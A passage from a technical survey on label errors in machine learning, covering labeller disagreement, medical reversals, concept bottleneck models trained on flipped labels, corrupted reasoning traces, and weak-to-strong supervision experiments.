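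Some errors came from a specialist's knowledge. One question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The reference answer was "less than 1", because chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting and when checking. This is true of the hardware, but the question was about the algorithm, for which the rate is exactly 1.

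### Disagreement is not the same as error

Many datasets come with a figure for how often the labellers agreed, but not for how often they were right. The agreement figure still puts a lower limit on the error rate. If two graders disagree about an image that has one correct grade, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. The doctors who graded retinal photographs in the study by Guan and colleagues disagreed 44.6% of the time, so on average they were wrong at least 22% of the time.

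Labelers can agree with each other and still have a high error rate, as the missed disease on dental x-rays showed. Disagreement can even be a good sign, since it may come from mistakes that a vote among the labelers would remove.

Data from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) show how far labelers share mistakes. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with three workers per image. Judged against the original labels, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority of three was wrong 9% of the time. If the workers had made mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the nine wrong classes, the majority would have been wrong only about 6% of the time.

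All three workers gave the same wrong label on about 240 images. If their mistakes had been independent and evenly spread, this would have happened on about three. On some of these images, the workers may have been right and the original label wrong. The 240 images are 0.48% of the set, and Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test labels. But errors that rare can't explain most of the difference between 6% and 9%.

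Workers confused cars and trucks far more often than other pairs. In CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with finer categories, photographs of shrews received one particular wrong label more often than the right one.

Experts and crowds can also differ after majority voting has removed most individual slips. Chong and colleagues used a set of tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word's part of speech. Several crowdworkers had labelled the same words in a separate project, and their majority label differed from the experts' label on 20.46% of the dataset. Most of that gap must come from mistakes the workers shared or from grammatical conventions they didn't know.

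### Splitting the variation into its sources

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement, like a survey or a psychological test. In their framework, the tendency of labeller i to label item j correctly on occasion t is

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j stands for the item's true label, β_j for how hard the item is for everyone, ρ_i for the labeller's lasting habits and σ_ijt for passing conditions such as tiredness. For tasks like judging whether a remark is offensive, where reasonable people differ, they add a term δ_ij for the labeller's own reading of the item.

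Asking the same person again averages out σ, and asking more people averages out ρ if their habits differ. Neither changes β, because every labeller faces the same difficult item.

Chew and colleagues studied labels for 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each choice. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written each one.

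A typical label had about an 18% chance of being wrong, meaning that it differed from the group's consensus. That chance rose to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to about 23% for a labeller one standard deviation less reliable than average, and to about 22% on a bad occasion.

When a label counted as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, differences between items almost disappeared and differences between people became large. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement on this task arises because people read sentences differently from one another, but each does so consistently. But four labellers are too few to estimate the differences between people precisely.

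Some pairs of people also accepted each other's labels more often than their individual strictness would predict. The researchers warn that such pairs may simply share a shortcut, such as judging by how many words the two sentences have in common.

In practice μ_j is the consensus label, so if all four people make the same mistake, the calculation counts all four labels as correct and treats the item as easy. Detecting that mistake requires evidence from outside the group of labellers.

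### Practices and definitions that expire

Medicine sometimes has such evidence, because a randomised trial can test a practice that doctors agree on. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counted medical reversals, which are established practices that a trial found to be no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. The review covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017.

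Of 3,017 randomised trials, 1,644 tested established practices, and 396 of those (about 24%) contradicted the practice they tested. The researchers had excluded another 19 candidate reversals because systematic reviews refuted them. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review.

One reversal concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and 5% of wearers had harmful side effects, compared with 1% of non-wearers. If doctors had labelled patient records before the trial to show who should get stockings, a second panel following the same guidelines would have confirmed most of the labels, and a model trained on those labels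 would have learned to recommend the stockings.

The 24% figure doesn't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found 11 reversed recommendations in a sample of 129 guidelines published over three decades. It used a stricter definition of reversal, counting only recommendations that a later edition advised against without offering a replacement.

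Trials can be wrong as well. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes an earlier review of 158 intensive care practices. Researchers had tried to reproduce the results for 66 of them, and in 56% of those cases the effects were inconsistent with the original study.

Labels can also become outdated when a definition changes. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, give the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that many medical models are built to predict. Its definition has kept changing, so many labels in older datasets no longer match current guidelines. As with the knee arthritis scale, an audit using the original rules would find nothing wrong with these labels.

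### Training on people's real mistakes

Audits give error rates and patterns, but measuring how much of the error a model learns requires training one on the faulty labels. Wei and colleagues did this with the CIFAR-10 labels. For comparison, they made artificial labels with the same rate of each type of confusion, such as trucks labelled as cars, but assigned the mistakes to random images within each class. They trained the same network on each set and tested it on the original test labels.

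| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human mistakes | Accuracy with artificial mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | treated as 0% | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With the majority labels, human mistakes lowered the network's accuracy by about 5 points, and artificial ones lowered it by less than 1. The two sets of labels have the same rates of confusion between classes, so the difference must come from which images are mislabeled. People tend to mislabel a truck when it looks like a car, and a network can learn that pattern.

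On CIFAR-100, however, the gap in accuracy between training on human mistakes and training on artificial ones was only 1.2 points. Training methods designed for bad labels helped a great deal. One of them, Divide-Mix, reached 92.6% accuracy with the worst set of human labels, almost as good as ordinary training on the original labels. About 60% of the images in that set still had correct labels, so the network had many good examples to learn from.

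In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied whether a network picks up the habits of the person who labelled its training data. They had 32 students sort 240 aerial photographs into six categories, such as river, runway and freeway, showing each one for at most two seconds. They then trained three types of network separately on each student's labels and tested them on 360 other photographs.

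In both experiments, the networks lost roughly half a point of accuracy for each point of human error. Each 1-point drop in a student's accuracy went with a drop of 0.42 to 0.56 points in the network's. On CIFAR-10, dividing the accuracy lost by the share of wrong human labels gives 0.57, 0.46 and 0.38 points for each 1% of wrong labels.

Each network's pattern of confusions also resembled that of the student who had labelled its training data more than that of a randomly chosen student. Human mistakes lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. But Peng and colleagues found no clear difference in average accuracy between networks trained on human mistakes and networks trained on artificial mistakes that kept the student's rates of confusion between categories. Their study is therefore weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results that it matters which particular images people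 get wrong.

Both experiments tested the networks on better labels than the ones used for training, but developers often don't have better labels. Chong and colleagues examined what happens when the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. They replaced up to 20% of the experts' labels on the tweets with either artificial or human mistakes, trained a language model on the resulting labels, and scored it against both clean and faulty test labels.

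The model's score on the clean labels stayed high even when many training labels had artificial mistakes, but it fell steadily as the number of human mistakes grew. People's mistakes depended on the text, so the model could learn to predict them. They were also harder to find, because the model was often as confident in a wrong human label as in a correct one, while artificial mistakes were easy to spot.

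For the more realistic kinds of human mistake, the model's score on the faulty test labels rose as the number of mistakes grew, even though the model was getting worse. A developer who had only the crowd's labels would not have seen the decline.

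## Experiments that put errors into concept labels

In a concept bottleneck model, errors in the concept labels enter one step before the final answer. Most experiments that deliberately add such errors have used CUB, the dataset of bird photographs behind the bird results described earlier. CUB's concept labels already contained an error before these experiments.

### An error that came from cleaning the data

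CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, and they often disagreed over fine distinctions, such as whether a belly was red or rufous (reddish-brown). Koh and colleagues applied the species-wide majority vote described earlier, then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

This vote removes slips, but it creates new errors in species whose members look different. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red shoulder patch, and females are streaky brown. If most of the photographs show males, the vote gives every female the same wrong label, black. It also assigns a beak shape to birds whose beaks are hidden. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for hidden body parts and differences between sexes and ages, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset. Their test-time corrections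 follow the same rule, so "correcting" a female's wing color can mean changing it from brown to black.

The vote also gives every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, so the labels become a code for the species. A network that recognises the species from its overall shape can therefore predict the correct leg colour without using the legs in the image.

Error rates depended heavily on whether a network had to rely on these labels. The independent and sequential bottlenecks misidentified 24.0% and 24.3% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint bottleneck. The network with an auxiliary loss did much better than the independent and sequential bottlenecks, and beat even the standard network. The labels helped this network, which could use them along with everything else in the photograph. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of reducing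 a photograph to 112 answers.

### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, independently of all the others. Their main experiments used independent training, so both parts of the model learned from the flipped labels. On CUB they got these results:

| Labels flipped | Concepts predicted correctly | Species named correctly | Species named correctly after correcting every concept |
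|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points, and with 40% flipped the model could barely identify bird species. Park and colleagues also gave photographs random wrong species names. That did little damage on its own, and flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as doing both.

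Concept accuracy looks much better than species accuracy partly because it averages 112 answers for each bird. At 96.5%, the model gets about 4 attributes wrong per bird, and at 85.4% it gets about 16 wrong. Most attributes are also absent from most birds, so a model can score well by usually answering "no".

The errors were concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on these concepts was 39.6%, worse than tossing a coin, while accuracy on the rest was still 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the model's answer were all among that 23%.

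The last column of the table gives accuracy after the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its clean label. The model trained on 30% flips then correctly identified 89.4% of the birds, so its second part still worked reasonably well with good inputs. At 40% flips, the same replacement raised accuracy only to 53.1%, below the 74.3% that the clean model reached using its own predicted concepts. The second part of the 40% model had learned the wrong relationship between concepts and species, which correcting the concepts for individual birds could not repair.

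The other dataset was AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals, described by 85 attributes. Flipping 30% of its labels lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 77.1%, a loss of 9.4 points, compared with 51 points on the bird dataset. Flipping 40% lowered accuracy to 41.9%.

### Why the slips didn't average out

These results seem to contradict the earlier theory, in which random errors below 50% leave the most common label unchanged. They also look worse than those of Guan and colleagues' digit classifier, which still worked when 80% of its labels were wrong. Simple calculations help to test several possible explanations.

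One possible explanation is that CUB has too few photographs. After a fifth of the training set is set aside for validation, about 24 photographs per species remain. With 40% of the labels flipped, repeating the majority vote within each species would give the wrong answer for about 16% of the attributes, or 18 of the 112, so scarcity is a real problem at that level. With 20% flipped, however, fewer than one vote in a thousand would be wrong. Nearly all the information needed to recover the clean labels was still in the data, yet the model lost 24 points because it failed to average out the errors as a simple count could have.

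The model's task is harder than the vote's, because its first part learns concepts from photographs without information about which birds belong to the same species. AwA2 has hundreds of photographs per kind of animal, which probably helps explain why the losses there were smaller with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, although 50 kinds of animals are also easier to tell apart than 200 kinds of birds. But with 40% flipped, the AwA2 model still lost more than half its accuracy, while a vote over hundreds of photographs would almost never be wrong.

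The rarity of some concepts is a better explanation for the damage at low noise. If one bird in ten has an attribute, 480 of 4,800 training photographs should be marked "yes" and 4,320 "no". Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 432 correct "yes" labels and adds 432 false ones, so half the "yes" labels are wrong. Flipping 40% leaves 288 correct ones and adds 1,728 false ones, for a total of 2,016. This agrees with a count by Park and colleagues, who found that at 40% most concepts had roughly 2,000 "yes" labels, whether they were originally rare or common. The very uneven accuracy also fits this explanation, since a model that answers "absent" too often will do well on most attributes and badly on those a bird has.

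A network can also memorise individual wrong labels, because a photograph with a flipped label keeps that label throughout training. Sharpness-aware training, described below, is meant to discourage this. If memorisation were the main problem, the method should help much more when labels are noisy. With the network used in the main experiments, the gain instead shrank from 4.7 points with clean labels to 3.9 with 20% flipped and 1.0 with 40%. With two other image networks, the method added about 4 points with clean labels but 11 and 16 with 20% flipped. So memorisation seems to matter a good deal for some networks and less for others.

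Finally, independent training adds to the damage. The second part learns from labels with random flips but is then given predictions with different kinds of errors. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by keeping the same first part and training the second on its predictions. With 30% of concept labels flipped, this raised species accuracy from 23.3% to 47.0%, so the concept predictions still contained a lot of information that the independently trained second part couldn't use. With 40% flipped, the sequential model reached only 6.1%.

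The collapse to 4% therefore reflects the strict bottleneck, rare concepts and small dataset more than a general effect of random error. The theory predicts which answer training would favor with enough data, but a particular network may not find that answer from 24 photographs per species.

### Remedies

Sharpness-aware training looks for network weights that still work after a small change. For weights w and a nudge ε of limited size, it minimises

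the largest value of loss(w + ε)

Each update first moves the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then computes the correction from there. A network that has fitted a few flipped labels tends to do badly after such a move, so the method favours smoother solutions. On CUB with 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. On AwA2 it added 3.4 points with 20% of labels flipped and 4.7 with 40%.

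Human corrections helped more at moderate noise, provided they targeted the right concepts. Park and colleagues ranked concepts by how uncertain the model was about them. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten chosen at random. With 40% flipped, accuracy reached only 10.7% after correcting the ten most uncertain concepts. These simulated corrections came from the species-level labels, so each one also revealed part of the set of concept labels that identifies the species.

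Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the concept loss instead, borrowing from methods that train language models on people's preferences between two answers. For each concept, the network samples an answer from its own predicted probabilities. Training pushes the network toward the recorded label only when the sampled answer differs from it. The loss ranks the label above the sampled answer but doesn't require the label to be correct.

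Let q be the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The ordinary loss pushes q up with a strength of 1 − q. The new loss pushes with the same strength, but only when the drawn label differs from the recorded one. This happens with probability 1 − q, so the average push is (1 − q)². At q = 0.9, the ordinary push is 0.1 and the new one averages 0.01. Once the network gives a label a high probability, the new loss therefore does much less to push it toward certainty.

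A model trained with the new loss still favours the correct answer, but less confidently. If 10% of the labels for a feature are flipped, the ordinary loss settles at a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer. The new loss settles at a probability of q = 0.75, where 0.9(1 − q)² = 0.1q². Penaloza and colleagues also prove that label noise disturbs the new loss's updates less than the ordinary loss's. This is partly because all the updates are smaller, so the proof alone doesn't show that they point in a better direction.

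The experimental results are stronger. With no errors added to the labels, the new loss raised a joint bottleneck's accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% on CUB and from 90.0% to 91.5% on AwA2. This may be partly because training crops photographs at random, which can make a correct label wrong. For example, "striped tail" no longer describes the image if the crop cuts off the tail.

The researchers then altered labels within groups of related concepts, so that a bird with red wings might be recorded as having brown ones. Each concept score in this table is the chance that the network ranks a bird with a feature above a bird without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

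| Groups altered | Species, ordinary loss | Concepts, ordinary loss | Species, preference loss | Concepts, preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 0.937 | 80.0% | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 0.914 | 79.6% | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 0.851 | 79.3% | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 0.757 | 78.4% | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 0.652 | 78.0% | 0.695 |

The preference loss was better throughout. With 40% of groups altered, its species accuracy fell by only 2 points, although its concept score dropped from 0.952 to 0.695. The network could still name birds almost as well as before, probably because the concept scores carried information about the species that had little to do with the concepts' names.

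### Correct answers from concepts that have lost their meaning

That is leakage, and joint training allows it. When Park and colleagues trained the two parts together on CUB with 40% of labels flipped, the model still classified 50.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 4.0% under independent training. But its concept accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 85.4% for the independent model. On AwA2, the joint model's accuracy on animals fell from 88.8% with clean labels to 81.7%, and its concept accuracy also fell to about 57%.

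Noisy concept labels make it easier for a model to encode the species in small differences between its concept scores. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the score that best fits them is 0.6 for a feature that is present and 0.4 for one that is absent. The labels then no longer pull the scores strongly toward 0 or 1, so the task loss can adjust them.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed how much information about the task a single concept score can contain, even without added noise. They trained bottlenecks on the knee x-ray task with only one of the ten concepts, and compared them with predicting the arthritis grade from the radiologist's own value for that concept. For the least informative concept, the radiologist's value gave a typical error of 0.80 of a grade. The joint bottleneck's score for the same concept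 gave an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. An independently trained bottleneck, whose concept score could not adjust to the task, had an error of 0.79.

The joint model recovered most of the information the other nine concepts would have provided, but only by turning one concept into something close to a severity grade. A doctor reading the score would mistake it for a rating of one feature of the knee.

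Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced each concept in the bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. This also happened with independent training, where the task can't affect how the model learns the concepts. The species-level labels may explain this. If every bird of a species has the same recorded leg colour, a model can predict that label as well from the rest of the body as from the legs. The researchers caution that such maps may not be well suited to bottleneck models, so this is weaker evidence than the x-ray result.

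Omitting a concept can also distort the concepts that people did label. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a missing concept conflicts with the known ones. In the earlier example of knee pain, joint narrowing looked more important than it was because it was positively correlated with an unrecorded cause of pain. If the correlation were negative, narrowing would look less important than it is, because knees with more narrowing would tend to have less of the other cause.

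Parisini and colleagues derive the best possible accuracy for a yes-or-no task when a model sees only the known concepts. In the smallest case there is one known concept with variance 1 and one missing concept, and both matter equally. Let k be the covariance between them, and let the part of the missing concept that can't be predicted from the known one also have variance 1. With no other noise, their formula becomes

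accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(1 + k)/π

for k above −1. If the two are unrelated, the best accuracy is 75%. At k = 0.6 it rises to 82%, and at k = −0.6 it falls to 62%. The known concept is measured perfectly in all three cases, and more labels for it would change nothing.

In 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate and predicted the known concepts less well when a concept missing from their list opposed the known ones. An unrestricted network did about equally well whether the missing concept opposed or reinforced the known ones, so the task itself hadn't become harder. The researchers then trained models to distinguish gulls from terns using "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape". Adding the missing concept "solid wing pattern" changed how the model represented the first two and reduced the measured conflict. The statistical evidence for that reduction is weak (p = 0.049),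 but the simulations suggest how an outdated concept list could harm a model even if every label on it is correct.

### Concepts labelled by other models

Human concept labels are expensive, so many developers now use labels from language or vision models instead. These labels still reflect human categories, because the models learned from text and captions that people wrote, and they also contain the models' own errors.

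Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built concept bottlenecks for classifying text. ChatGPT listed concepts typical of each class, such as positive or negative reviews. A separate model then scored how similar each text was to each concept. Because these scores were often wrong, the researchers added a step called automatic concept correction, which sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed the concept under a different class from the text's.

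This step raised accuracy by about 3.6 points on average over four datasets. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary fine-tuned model. But the step uses the correct answer to edit the concept labels. If a favourable restaurant review complains about slow service, and slow service is on the list for negative reviews, the step sets the score for slow service to zero. As with the vote over bird species, the labels become cleaner because they describe the class more and the individual example less.

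Sun and colleagues asked people whether the texts that most strongly activated a concept matched its name, and their model got better ratings than earlier models. This is some evidence that the concepts kept their meaning. But it doesn't test the mixed reviews, because the texts that activate a concept most strongly are likely to be clear examples of it.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared machine-made labels with human ones and found that their quality varied widely between datasets. On CUB, a vision model called Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, meaning that the features it marked were usually correct and it missed few of those people had recorded. On photographs of celebrities, the best model had a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. On computer-generated pictures of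 simple coloured shapes, the best precision was only 32%, perhaps because the models' training data contained few such images.

Bottlenecks trained on these machine-made labels could still give good final answers. On the shapes, one method scored 0.96 out of 1 for its final answers but 0.31 for its concepts, while a bottleneck trained on human labels scored 0.99 for both. On the celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict each person's recorded gender, every machine-labelled model matched or beat the human-labelled one on the final answer but scored worse on the concepts.

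To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sorted the concepts from least to most related to the answer. They trained simple classifiers on the first concept, then the first two, and so on, using either the true labels or the model's scores. If the model's scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, the excess counts as leakage. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.64 for the machine-labelled shapes model described above and 0.18 for the human-labelled one.

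Machine labels don't always cause leakage. On CUB, all the machine-labelled models had leakage scores of 0.02 or less, compared with 0.10 for the human-labelled model. Models that do badly on the task also tend to get low leakage scores, since they have less information to leak, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because one of the machine-labelled models was almost as good at naming birds as the human-labelled one.

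All these comparisons treat human labels as the truth. If those labels follow the species-level convention, a vision model that predicts brown wings for a female red-winged blackbird is marked wrong. Agreement with the labels then partly measures how well a model reproduces the labelers' shortcut.

### From random flips to misconceptions

Flipping labels at random imitates shared errors poorly. A labeller who doesn't know the word "rufous" will call every rufous belly red, and so will a second labeller with the same vocabulary.

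Some experiments used noise with more structure. Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels that CUB's crowdworkers had given the highest confidence rating and 40% of those with the lowest, so the errors fell mostly on difficult photographs, as real errors do. The preference loss again did better than the ordinary one, with 79.3% of species correct against 73.3%. Park and colleagues tried altering neighbouring concepts in the list together, and scrambling labels within groups such as wing colour. At high noise levels, concept accuracy fell slightly more than with independent flips, but the overall pattern was similar. In all these experiments, the labels to change were still picked at random, so two similar birds could end up with opposite errors.

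The experiment closest to planting a misconception used labels from ChatGPT. Park and colleagues asked it which attributes on the CUB list each species has, and its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so this low figure probably reflects mainly the attributes marked as present. Yet a bottleneck trained on ChatGPT's labels classified 68.5% of the birds correctly, only 5.8 percentage points below the one trained on human labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the human labels had reduced accuracy by almost three times as much.

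This is probably because ChatGPT labelled species rather than photographs, so if it wrongly gave a species a red belly, every photograph of that species got the same error. Labels that misdescribe a bird can still identify its species, as long as they are consistent within each species and differ between species. Random flips remove that consistency.

Species accuracy is therefore a bad test for this kind of error. A bottleneck could learn that a rufous-bellied species has a red belly, name the species correctly every time, and pass any concept test that used the same labels. But if a birdwatcher corrected "red" to "rufous", the model could name the wrong bird, because its second part had learned to expect "red" for that species.

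## Experiments that put errors into reasoning steps and answers

Unlike a concept bottleneck, a language model that writes out its reasoning can still use the question when it answers, so it may reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Researchers have tested how much wrong steps matter by putting errors into worked solutions and training models on them.

### Wrong digits and scrambled steps

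Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Another AI model had written them, including its false starts and checks, and all of them reached the correct answer. The researchers damaged the solutions in different ways and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on each version. They then compared the copies' average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

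| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| A similar number of solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

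Randomising 70% of the digits lowered the score by only 4.3 points, while randomising all of them left a model that could solve almost nothing. The earlier arithmetic on random errors helps explain the sudden drop. Each replacement is a random digit from 0 to 9, so at 70% the original digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% replaced by the same digit), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. At 100%, every digit is equally likely, so the text no longer indicates which one is right. This arithmetic leaves out that a model also has to predict each digit from earlier digits that may be wrong.

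The solutions with wrong answers are a more realistic test because they contain mistakes that a capable model made. They lowered the score by 3.2 points, perhaps because a solution can reach a wrong answer through mostly correct steps. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, has only 30 problems, and a single one changes the average by 0.8 points.

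Shuffling the steps did more harm than most of the wrong digits. Training on steps taken from other solutions left the model 12 points worse than before training, even though those solutions were correct. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had anything to reconsider. The shuffled solutions all had the same kind of fault, which the model learned, whereas wrong digits differed from one solution to the next.

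The original model could already solve more than half of the problems. Training on a few thousand solutions probably taught it to check its work and try other approaches, habits it could learn even from text with bad arithmetic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model has to learn a new subject from faulty steps.

### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of earlier knowledge by training small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search for a path, and a correct path. The records came from A*, an algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Because the records list each square with these two distances, a program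 can check every line.

For a second training set, the researchers kept the mazes and the correct paths but swapped the search records, giving each maze a record from a different maze. They trained models on 500,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 new mazes of each type:

| Mazes used in training | Search records | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, no loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
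| Branching, no loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching, no loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records did better in every comparison here, although they never wrote a valid search record before a correct path. Even for the models trained on correct records, only 81.1% of the correct paths on mazes with randomly placed walls came after a valid record. The checking program rejects a record if even one line is wrong, so some of the invalid records may have been nearly right.

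Irrelevant records produced the same rise from 10% to 80%, so most of the rise probably didn't come from the records teaching the model to search. It may have come from the extra computation a model can do while it writes. That explanation can't hold for every task, because the proof described earlier, that intermediate labels make parity learnable, depends on those labels being correct. Still, the maze result shows that a gain over training on answers alone is weak evidence that a model has learned what the steps mean.

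Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. On the mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model that had learned from correct records rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came after a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Why a wrong step may not reach the answer

In the maze experiment, every training example ended with a correct path, and the model had access to the maze while writing it. A swapped record doesn't help predict that path, so training doesn't push the model to rely on the record's content. The record works like the side branch of an auxiliary loss, and its errors don't carry over to the path.

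With a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes, swapping a few of the records lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it to the original level or higher. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A likely reason is that a model trained on mostly correct records learns to use them rather than ignore them, so a wrong one can lead it to a wrong answer.

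This may also explain why irrelevant steps hurt the mathematics model but not the maze model. Each swapped maze record was still a coherent search of some maze. The mathematics solutions mixed steps from several problems and disrupted a model that could already reason fairly well.

Neither study tested a misconception that runs through both the steps and the answer. Suppose every solution in a training set assumes that a 20% price cut followed by a 20% rise restores the original price, when a price of 100 actually falls to 80 and rises only to 96. The wrong steps predict the recorded answers, so a model does better in training by following them. Looking back at the question won't help unless the model has some other reason to prefer the right answer.

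### Answers from a weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the answers themselves are mistaken. The researchers used a small model in place of people to test whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The small model learned a task from true labels and then labelled new examples. A larger model, the student, trained on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trained on true labels to show how well it could perform.

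The researchers report the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In the ImageNet experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image network that classified 56.6% of the photographs correctly. The student used features from DINO, a newer network that had learned from images without labels. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%, of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels.

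The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. In both cases, students partly learned their supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the labels more closely. Using true labels to stop training at the best moment would have let students recover about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks.

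### Errors that a student can and can't imitate

In an appendix to the same paper, Burns and colleagues separated the accuracy of the labels from the pattern of their errors. They recorded a medium-sized language model's internal features for each of a set of science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first k of these features, and the student was a classifier that used all of them. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features no weight.

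With these labels, the student did little better than its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it had learned from.

In a third version, they took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features and flipped some of them at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. Averaging over about 13,000 examples removed the random errors but not the supervisor's own mistakes. A developer who knows only that 25% of the labels are wrong can't tell which of these results to expect.

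In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to each question and asked what the student thought. The students could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating that opinion, and the share of the gap they recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

One remedy is to let the student partly trust itself. Burns and colleagues replaced the training target with

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

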